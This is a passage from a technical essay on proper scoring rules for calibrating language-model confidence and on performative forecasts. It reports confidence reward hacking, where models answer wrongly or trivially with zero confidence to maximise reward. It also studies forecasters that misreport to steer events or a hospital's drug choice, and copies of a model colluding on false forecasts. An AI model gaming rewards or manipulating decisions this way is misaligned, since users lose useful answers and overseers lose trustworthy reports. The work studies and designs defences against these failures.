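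The correction depends on the questions used to fit it. If the true probability for x = 2 later rises to 0.9, the raw report of 0.72 is wrong by 0.18 and the corrected report of 0.6 by 0.3. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found this kind of reversal in image classifiers. Corrections helped on familiar or mildly distorted images, but under severe changes they could leave a model worse calibrated than it was without them. In language models, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one correction method did worse than raw token probabilities when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another.

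A developer can sometimes adapt the correction by giving more weight to the old questions that most resemble the new ones. As *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains, this works if similar questions have the same chance of each answer in both sets and the old set includes every kind of question in the new one. A developer without answers to the new questions usually cannot check the first condition.

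Even a flexible correction may not help much if the model's probabilities contain little information about correctness. Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a GRPO-trained model's token probabilities whether its answers were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.370 to 0.363 on one set of competition problems, and its average over the five benchmarks rose from 0.248 to 0.271.

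## Models that answer wrongly so that their confidence scores well

In the scoring theorem, a forecaster chooses the report but not the event. A weather forecaster who finds rain hard to predict cannot switch to forecasting an easier event. But when a language model answers a question and then states its confidence, the scored event is "this answer is right", so the model can influence the event by choosing the answer.

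Suppose a model's best answer to a question about a date has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the model honestly reports a confidence of 0.6, its average Brier reward is −(0.6 × 0.4), or −0.24. If it instead answers "banana" and reports a confidence of 0, its reward is 0, the highest possible. Even an answer with a 0.95 chance of being right, reported honestly, gets a lower average reward of −0.0475.

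The theorem still holds, because an honest confidence report is best for any given answer, and the honest report for "banana" is 0. If a model always answered this way, its confidence reports would be honest and perfectly calibrated, but its answers would be useless. This differs from sandbagging, in which a model accepts a lower score in return for some other gain, because here the wrong answer scores higher. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this way of raising the score "confidence reward hacking", and includes refusals such as "Unknown" if the grader counts them as wrong.

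An honest forecaster with belief p has an expected reward G(p), which is a convex function of p. For the Brier reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that is 0 at both ends and lowest at one half. When the event is fixed, p is fixed too, so the curve's shape doesn't matter. But a model that chooses its answer can lower p to any level down to 0, for instance by giving its best answer some of the time and nonsense the rest of the time. If G(0) is higher than G(p) for its best answer, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

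### A bonus for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, repair the reward by adding 1 for a correct answer. This is RLCR, the method that Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used in the experiments described above. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports r, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The bonus adds p whatever the model reports, so the honest report is still best. With r = p, the expression simplifies to p², which rises with p. The answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct now scores 0.36, and "banana" still scores 0.

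Whether a model gains by giving up depends on the size of the bonus relative to the Brier term. If the developer doubles the Brier term and leaves the bonus at 1, an honest model's expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), or 2p² − p. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model scores better by giving up on those questions. With a weight of k on the Brier term, giving up scores better when p is below 1 − 1/k, so the largest safe weight is 1. If the logarithmic reward replaces the Brier reward, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65.

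The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. A surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every row.

| Reward | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | Giving up pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | Always, short of certainty |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | Never |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | Below 0.5 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | Below about 0.65 |

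Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus must be at least as large as the biggest advantage that the scoring rule alone gives a wrong answer over a right one at the same confidence. Under the Brier rule, a wrong answer with confidence r scores −r² and a right one scores −(1 − r)², so the advantage is 1 − 2r, which never exceeds 1. Under the logarithmic rule, the advantage is ln((1 − r)/r), which grows without limit as r approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every confidence.

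### The general condition

In RLCR the bonus is the same at every confidence. Tan and colleagues let the reward be any pair of smooth functions, f(r) for a right answer with confidence r and g(r) for a wrong one, and work out which pairs encourage both honesty and effort.

To reward honest confidence reports, f and g must be the two scores from the convex construction of proper scoring rules described earlier, with f(r) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and g(r) = G(r) − rG′(r).

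A scoring rule rewards effort only if an honest model's expected reward G(p) rises with p. The slope of G at p is f(p) − g(p), the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn at that confidence. Because G is convex, this difference is smallest near a confidence of 0. A developer therefore only needs to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to 0.

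At a confidence of 0, RLCR gives right and wrong answers the same reward, 0, so it only just avoids favoring the wrong one. Doubling the Brier term makes the right answer earn −1, while the wrong one still earns 0. With the logarithmic reward, the right answer's reward falls to minus infinity. A reward for correctness alone always favors the right answer, but it is the same at every confidence, so the model has no reason to report its confidence honestly.

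With the logarithmic reward, a model can't gain by answering wrongly if the developer limits the range of confidences and gives the logarithmic term a small enough weight. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest confidence a model could express was 1/202. If the logarithmic term has a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a right answer with that confidence earns 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less.

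A reward that meets the condition never gives a model a higher expected reward for answering less accurately, but it may add little when the model's accuracy improves. Under RLCR, raising the chance of a right answer from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under a reward for correctness alone. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.0925 under RLCR. RLCR therefore gives a model less incentive to improve on the questions it most often gets wrong.

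### Training with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally its confidence. The researchers trained it with GRPO but left out the division by the spread of rewards, a step that distorts confidence.

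They measured the model's accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
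| Correctness only, plus a second model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR thus removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, the ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was about 73 percent with both. OLMo-2-7B, from a different developer, improved about as much on HotpotQA as Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B improved less; its ECE was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the correctness reward.

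The written analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its ECE just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results on the other tasks are much weaker, and the average ECE of 0.21 combines errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model was right 91 percent of the time but had an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been far too cautious. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it was right 12 percent of the time with an ECE of 0.34, so it was far too confident. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because it was nearly certain of everything and most of its answers there were right. On unfamiliar tasks, when the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the RLCR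 model's average confidences in the different answers often summed to more than 1, although at most one answer could be right.

One variant produced errors that look like confidence reward hacking but probably have another cause. Before RLCR training on mathematics, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 sample analyses of uncertainty. This improved calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for plain RLCR. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt instruction not to put in arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8 percent. The model had apparently learned to answer with numbers because the answers to its mathematics problems were always numbers.

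### Training with rewards that favour giving up

Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the Brier reward alone, starting from the model that had reached 63 percent accuracy on HotpotQA. Its accuracy fell to zero. It wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and because these answers were all wrong, its ECE and Brier loss were perfect.

Tan and colleagues compared many rewards on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using HotpotQA and a modified version of it, along with two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and the more advanced DeepMath-103K. In the modified HotpotQA, easy questions come with both necessary paragraphs, medium ones with one, and hard ones with neither. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models.

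| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier alone or logarithmic alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
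| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier term cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by only about a sixth on easy ones. The theory predicts this pattern for a model that stops trying to answer correctly when it is unlikely to succeed. Such selective hacking can be hard to spot because overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model improves on the questions it still tries to answer correctly.

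The same reward did no clear harm on BigMath or the original HotpotQA. The model trained only for correctness was right on about two thirds of the questions in these two sets, and on fewer than half in the two sets where the doubled Brier term did damage. If a model cannot tell in advance which questions it will get wrong, its chance of being right on each is close to its overall average, and at two thirds it earns more reward by trying than by giving up. This would explain the pattern but not its full extent, since accuracy on DeepMath fell to zero even on easy questions, where the model trained only for correctness reached 53 percent. Perhaps the model gave up early in training, when its chances were lower, and so never learned to solve them. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

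The two studies got different results with the logarithmic reward. Damani and colleagues first tried it on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw or enter −1 to abstain. Its chance of being right was usually well below 0.65. With the logarithmic reward, it entered −1 with a confidence of 0 almost every time. With RLCR, it kept guessing and was right 34 percent of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. Damani and colleagues then used the logarithmic reward on their HotpotQA training questions. Accuracy was 59.5 percent and they saw no hacking, whereas Tan and colleagues' smaller model collapsed on very similar data. Damani and colleagues suspect that both the data and the size of the model matter. An incentive to give up therefore creates a risk that the model will do so, and a developer cannot infer from one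 successful run that the reward is safe.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee good accuracy either. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested pays r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. It is safe in theory, but training with it gave only 29.2 percent accuracy on hard DeepMath problems, compared with 41.9 percent for training on correctness alone. A possible reason is that it gives little reward for progress on difficult questions. When p is 0.1, its expected reward rises with p about half as fast as RLCR's and a tenth as fast as a correctness reward.

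This reward also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. For a model that believes 0.5, reporting 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.055 and reporting 0.3 lowers it by 0.032, while under RLCR either report lowers it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues built a range of safe rewards that differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. In theory the same report is best under all of them, but the trained models tended to be less overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence more heavily. They found broadly similar results with Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, which they trained on fewer datasets.

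### Holding the answer fixed

Another way to prevent hacking is to stop the confidence reward from influencing the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its answer first and then treats that answer as part of the question. Training changes only how the model produces its confidence. The event, whether the answer is correct, is then fixed, as it is for the weather forecaster, so the ordinary theorem applies. Even the logarithmic reward is safe to use in this setup, although the paper caps it to avoid infinite penalties.

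Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions from TriviaQA lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.35 to 0.02. The same network writes the answer and the confidence, so this training could also have changed the model's accuracy, but accuracy was 63.1 percent before and after. In a separate training run, ECE on questions with several correct answers fell from 0.53 to 0.08.

As with RLCR, the benefit transferred unevenly. Training on TriviaQA lowered the model's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11, but its ECE on CommonsenseQA stayed just under 0.3. Its confidence on CommonsenseQA did become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 64 percent of the time, up from 54 percent.

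This method does not train the model to find better answers, so higher accuracy requires separate training. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this two-stage approach, applying a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence of a model they had already trained for correctness. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0 percent, about the same as with RLCR, but ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that learning both skills together helps, or that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point.

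### Letting the model decline

A developer may want a model to decline to answer some questions. For someone asking about a drug dose, "I don't know" is better than an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right. Rewarding only correct answers discourages models from declining, because a guess might earn something and a refusal never does. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that such rewards encourage models to make things up, and they propose a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold the developer chooses.

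An attempt with a chance p of being right then has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3, so an answer with a 0.6 chance is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and the model should decline. With t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 and the same answer is worth 0.2. A deliberately wrong answer always loses points if t is above 0, so the model has no reason to write "banana" when it can openly decline.

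The penalty discourages guessing, but it reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. Damani and colleagues found the same limitation with a similar reward, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they asked the model trained with this reward for numerical confidences, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, hardly better than the 0.37 after training on correctness alone.

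Testing the model at every threshold from 0 to 1 gives a full confidence report, where stating a confidence of r means attempting the question at every threshold up to r and declining at the rest. Suppose the developer weights the result at each threshold t by 2(1 − t) and adds up the results. A right answer then earns 2(1 − t) at each threshold from 0 to r, for a total of 1 − (1 − r)². A wrong answer loses 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) = 2t at each of those thresholds, for a total loss of r². These are exactly the rewards of RLCR.

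Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that meets their condition is a weighted sum of this kind, plus one fixed amount for a right answer and another, no larger, for a wrong one. The weights reflect which thresholds matter most to the developer. RLCR gives the least weight to thresholds near 1, the ones that matter to a user who can act only on a nearly certain answer. Equal weights produce a reward that gives r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence r approaches 1. This reward would suit such a user better, but the model learned less under it on DeepMath.

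## Forecasts that change the event they predict

A model that answers "banana" determines which event is scored by choosing its answer. Even when somebody else has fixed the question, a forecaster may influence the event. If a newspaper's AI announces that a bank run is likely, readers may rush to withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Such a forecast is performative, meaning that publishing it changes the event's probability. The scoring theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the forecaster, like McCarthy's weatherman, has no such influence.

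Let p(r) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has published the report r. A forecaster who understands this influence has an expected Brier reward of

−p(r)(1 − p(r)) − (r − p(r))²

The second term is the usual penalty for an inaccurate report. The first term is the loss from the event's own unpredictability, and it shrinks as p(r) approaches 0 or 1. A performative forecaster, unlike a weather forecaster, can reduce this loss too. Making the event more predictable therefore raises the expected reward, even if the report becomes somewhat less accurate.

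### The bank run

The newspaper example comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their example, the probability of a run after a report of r is

p(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

A report r is a fixed point if it is still correct after publication, so that p(r) = r. This bank has three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the AI forecasts 10 percent, depositors stay calm enough for the chance of a run to be 10 percent, while a forecast of 90 percent causes enough panic to raise the chance to 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues call a performative forecast honest if it is a fixed point, because the forecaster still believes it after making it.

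| Report | Probability of a run after the report | Expected Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

An AI that maximized the Brier reward would announce that a run is certain, although a forecast of 10 percent would have been exactly right. Under the logarithmic rule, forecasting certainty is too risky, but the best forecast is still about 97 percent.

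A forecaster that had to choose a fixed point would still prefer some fixed points to others. An honest report r has an expected score of G(r), where G is the strictly convex function behind the scoring rule. A strictly convex function is never highest at a point between two others, so under every strictly proper rule the forecaster prefers one of the outer fixed points to the one in the middle.

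### One honest report and a better one

The problem does not depend on having several fixed points. Suppose that publishing r makes the event's probability

p(r) = 0.6 + 0.25(r − 0.6)

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls this kind of influence drift, because the probability moves part of the way towards the report, in this case a quarter. The only fixed point is 0.6. Substituting p(r) into the expected Brier reward and multiplying out gives

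−(0.45 − 0.65r + 0.5r²)

The slope of this expression is 0.65 − r, so the best report is 0.65. The event then has probability 0.6125.

| Report | Event's probability | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6000 | 0.24000 | 0 | −0.24000 |
| 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.23734 | 0.00141 | −0.23875 |

The exaggeration makes the event slightly more predictable, and this gain is about twice the loss from the inaccurate report.

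A forecast can also make its own prediction less likely to come true. If a candidate looks certain to win, some supporters may not bother to vote. In Chan's model of this effect, a report of r moves the probability of winning a fraction 4(r − 0.5)² of the way back to one half. Suppose the candidate would win with probability 0.9 if the forecast were fifty-fifty. The fixed point is about 0.78, but the best report under the Brier rule is about 0.70. This understatement keeps more supporters voting, so the candidate wins with probability 0.83.

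Chan considers auditing forecasters and fining them for misreporting. In the drift example, an expected fine of 2(r − 0.6)² would lower the best report from 0.65 to 0.61. Larger fines would bring the best report closer to 0.6, but it would never reach 0.6 under a strictly proper rule. A fixed salary combined with the fine would make 0.6 the best report. However, the auditor needs some knowledge of the original probability to detect a misreport, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

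### What any scoring rule can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails for some form of influence, even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose the event's probability always equals the forecast, so p(r) = r. Every report is then a fixed point and earns G(r), and because G is strictly convex, some report earns more than a report of 0.6 does. If the influence is slightly weaker, so that the probability always ends up a little closer to 0.6 than the report was, 0.6 becomes the only fixed point. The reward for the better report barely changes, though, so it still earns more than a report of 0.6 does.

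Such failures are the normal case. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the functions are smooth, the slope of the expected reward is zero there. This gives

r − p(r) = p′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r)

where p′(r) is the strength of the influence at r. In the drift example, G′(r)/G″(r) is r − 0.5, so the error at 0.65 is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. For the best report to be a fixed point, the right-hand side has to be zero. Either the influence must vanish at exactly that report, or G must be flat there, which for the Brier rule happens only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this coincidence has probability zero if nature draws the influence function at random from a smooth family in which no particular value or slope has a positive probability. The result does not cover reports of 0 or 1, or events that the forecast cannot affect at all.

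By the same formula, the error is small when the report has little influence on the event. Suppose changing the report by some amount changes the event's probability by at most L times that amount. The best report is then within L/2 of the event's probability under the Brier rule, and within about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule. If L is below 1, dividing these limits by 1 − L bounds the best report's distance from the fixed point.

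A designer can also choose a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. With G(r) = exp(Kr)/K, this ratio is 1/K, so the error is at most L/K. For L = 0.25, setting K = 25 limits the error to at most one percentage point. But the penalties become extremely uneven. A small misreport is penalized about 65 times as heavily when the probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point would raise that ratio to about a billion billion. An AI trained on such a rule might learn little about events with probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every rule with a comparable guarantee, the unevenness must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

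A tuned rule also leaves the forecaster with a stake in the outcome. This one favours the highest fixed point, which for the newspaper's AI is a 90 percent chance of a bank run, while a mirrored version of the rule would favour the lowest fixed point.

Even this approach fails when there are three or more outcomes. If the designer knows only the limit L, no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for every possible influence. When L is small, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to L.

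Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters whose influence on the event was linear to see how large the errors might be. For two outcomes, the largest errors matched the theoretical limit up to L = 0.5. For example, if L is 0.25 and the fixed point is five sixths, the best report under the Brier rule is 1, but the event then has probability 0.875. Beyond L = 0.5 the errors fell, because the event's probability follows the report more closely and reports cannot go below 0 or above 1.

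For five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random influence functions and solved 948 of them within the time limit. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as if two of the five probabilities were each wrong by seven percentage points. In most cases, the distance was far below the theoretical limit. These are toy models, and nobody knows how strongly a real AI forecaster would influence the events it predicts.

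### Training that ignores the influence

A developer can train a model on recorded outcomes in two ways. The first treats each outcome as fixed and moves the report toward one that would have scored better. After a report of 0.65 in the drift example, the event happens 61.25 percent of the time, so on average this method lowers the report. It stops only at 0.6, where the average correction is zero. The second method tries different reports and makes those with higher rewards more likely. These rewards include the effect of each report on the event, so this method favours 0.65. Oesterheld and colleagues show that ordinary gradient training on a differentiable score belongs to the first kind, while policy gradients, the basis of GRPO and most reinforcement learning for language models, belong to the second.

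Repeated retraining is another version of the first method. Each new report equals the probability that the last one produced, so a first report of 0.9 leads to 0.675, then 0.619, then 0.605. The reports converge if their influence on the event is weak enough, but they can swing back and forth if the public reacts strongly against each forecast. With several fixed points, the result depends on the starting point. The newspaper's AI would end at 0.1 if it started just below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it started just above. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this arbitrary selection safer than a forecaster that chooses between calm and panic to improve its score, though it could still lead to panic.

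Developers can also avoid the problem during training by using past events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes language models trained with a variant of GRPO on questions about news events that had already resolved. No forecast could affect those outcomes, so the training could not reward influence. But a model may behave differently once people act on its forecasts. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model might learn to search for the forecast with the highest expected score, and then do the same for events it can influence. Even without such a search, developers or customers could end up favoring models that influence events if they keep choosing the ones with the best record on live events.

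### When a correct forecast does harm

Training of this kind aims for a fixed point, and at least one exists if p(r) is continuous. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because the public's reaction can make them wrong. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved in 1954 that forecasts can influence events and still be calibrated. Perdomo adds an efficient way to find such forecasts from data, even when the public's reaction changes abruptly, provided the forecaster may randomize.

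Perdomo proves that perfectly calibrated forecasts can be the worst available by the forecaster's own measure of accuracy. Suppose an event is certain to happen if the forecast probability is above one half, is certain not to happen if it is below one half, and has an even chance of happening if it is exactly one half. A forecast of one half is perfectly calibrated, but its expected Brier loss of 0.25 is higher than that of any other forecast.

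A fixed point can also harm people. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that patients with a certain tumour will die within weeks. If doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction, the patients die and the model scores very well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem. Neither a high score nor a correct forecast shows whether the forecast helped the patients.

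### Forecasts for each possible response

Suppose a Covid wave will come unless the authorities introduce social distancing, which they will do if the forecast probability of a wave is above one half. A forecast above one half then prevents the wave, and any other forecast allows it, so no single probability can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests asking for one forecast for each possible response. In this example, a forecast that gives a wave probability one without distancing and zero with it is correct whatever the authorities do.

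Making the forecast conditional on the response works if the forecast affects the event only through that response. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the conditional probabilities depend on the forecast again. Boeken and colleagues prove that knowing only which factors influence which is not enough to be sure that a correct forecast exists, unless the conditions cover every route from the forecast to the event.

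Ordinary scoring rules can still reward a false conditional forecast. In an example with numbers from Boeken and colleagues, a hospital chooses whichever of two drugs has the higher forecast chance of recovery. The true chances are 50 percent for drug A and 25 percent for drug B. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the hospital chooses A and the expected Brier reward is −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20 percent for A, the hospital chooses B and the expected reward rises to about −0.19, because recovery on B is easier to predict. The false forecast for A doesn't lower the score, since nobody takes drug A. This forecaster aims only to maximize its score, unlike the agents that valued permission to act.

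Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems for every way a decision might depend on the forecasts. They offer two repairs. The first is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a small proper score. Suppose the hospital pays 1 for a recovery and adds 0.2 × (1 − (y − r)²) for the drug it chose. An honest forecaster then earns 0.65 on average, and one who tells the lie about drug A earns about 0.41. The proper score must be too small to outweigh the difference between the drugs, so the hospital has to know roughly how large that difference is. It must also be able to express what it wants as a number.

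The second repair removes the reward for predictability. If n events follow the same forecast under the same condition and a share s of them happen, the penalty is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average, this penalty equals the squared difference between the report and the event's probability. In the drift example, the expected penalty is about 0.0014 for a report of 0.65 and zero for a report of 0.6, so honesty is best. The method needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, which rules out one-time events such as the failure of a particular bank. It also does not fully solve the hospital's problem, because a forecaster who lies about drug A but is right about drug B has an expected penalty of zero, the same as an honest forecaster.

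A hospital could test both forecasts by sometimes choosing a drug at random, but it would then give some patients the worse drug. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which proposes a way to score written advice, instead assumes that the advice does not affect the distribution of the outcome used for scoring. This is true, for instance, if the decision-maker decides before reading the advice.

### Competing forecasters

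Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and reward each one with their own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards the more predictable drug, because doing so raises everybody's score equally. The hospital uses the most favourable forecast for each drug and chooses the drug that looks best.

If one of two forecasters puts drug A at 20 percent and the other honestly says 50 percent, the hospital still chooses A, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.09 less than the other on average. If both say 20 percent, the hospital chooses B and both score zero, but either could gain 0.09 by honestly saying 50 percent instead. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the better drug and gets honest forecasts for it. Forecasts for the other drug may still be false, although honest ones would not lower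 a forecaster's score.

Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only such zero-sum rules can achieve this. The proof doesn't cover paying for recoveries, because that rule treats recovery and death differently. With a zero-sum rule, nobody has to specify in advance how good each outcome would be, which is often difficult.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker tended to choose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the training algorithm take account of how each forecast affected this choice. Networks trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results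 stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept improving.

Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate. When the competing forecasts came from two slightly different versions of the same network, it reduced manipulation faster and by more than removing the influence from training did. Hudson suspects this is because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions.

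The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. The two versions in the experiment could disagree, which is some evidence that the method tolerates small differences, but Hudson has not proved this or tested the method on real data. The theorems also assume that each forecaster maximizes only its own score. If two copies of a model were both optimizing for the hospital to choose drug B, they could give the same false forecast for drug A, and each would still score zero.

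## When the score is settled by a label that can be wrong

A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting their probability of the recorded outcome, whether or not the record is correct. Suppose rain forecasts are scored against a gauge that is often blocked and shows a dry day when it has rained. The forecaster's best report is then the probability that the gauge will show rain, rather than the probability that it will rain.

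For a language model, the record is often the verdict of a human grader or of another model. Suppose a model believes a claim with probability 0.3 and knows that graders accept 90 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. The probability that they will accept this claim is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

and 0.55 is therefore the best report under every strictly proper rule. Under the Brier rule it has an expected reward of −0.2475, while a report of 0.3 earns −0.31. The difference is the usual misreporting cost, (0.3 − 0.55)² = 0.0625, but now the model pays it for stating what it believes about the claim.

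If the error rates are the same for every claim, the best report for a belief of p is 0.4 + 0.5p. A reader who knows this can calculate p, but others will think the model considers the claim more likely true than false.

The errors also matter if the model has to answer "true" or "false" and earns a point when the grader agrees. To maximize its expected score, it should answer "true" whenever 0.4 + 0.5p is above 0.5, or equivalently when p is above 0.2. Balanced errors are less harmful. If graders misjudged 10 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, the best probability to report for a belief of 0.3 would be 0.34, but the best one-word answer would still be the one the model thinks more likely.

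### Correcting for the grader's errors

A developer who knows the error rates can build them into the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, construct a payment that equals, on average over the grader's errors, what the model would have earned if the truth had settled the score. Let S₁ be the ordinary score of a report when the claim is true, and S₀ its score when the claim is false. With the error rates above, the developer pays

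1.2 S₁ − 0.2 S₀ if the graders accept the claim, and 1.8 S₀ − 0.8 S₁ if they reject it.

If the claim is true, the average payment is 0.9(1.2 S₁ − 0.2 S₀) + 0.1(1.8 S₀ − 0.8 S₁), which simplifies to S₁. The same calculation for a false claim gives S₀. The best report for a belief of 0.3 is therefore 0.3 again.

The correction makes the score noisier. A report of 0.3 scores −0.57 if the graders accept the claim and 0.23 if they reject it, a gap twice as wide as under the ordinary Brier rule. The correction divides the ordinary gap by the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.9 − 0.4. If graders accepted 80 percent of false claims instead of 40, the gap would be ten times as wide as the ordinary one. If they accepted true and false claims equally often, their verdicts would carry no information about which claims are true, and no correction could work.

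Liu and Chen also show how to estimate unknown error rates from how often graders agree. Suppose 60 percent of a large set of claims are true. With the same error rates, one grader accepts 70 percent of the claims, two graders both accept 55 percent, and three all accept about 46 percent. These figures fit only the correct explanation and one other, in which 40 percent of the claims are true and graders accept 40 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones. To choose between them, the developer only has to know whether more than half of the claims are true.

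This method assumes that graders make mistakes independently and at the same rates for every claim. A subtle error that fools nearly every grader breaks both assumptions. The graders then agree, and the developer mistakes their agreement for accuracy.

### Predicting text that contains errors

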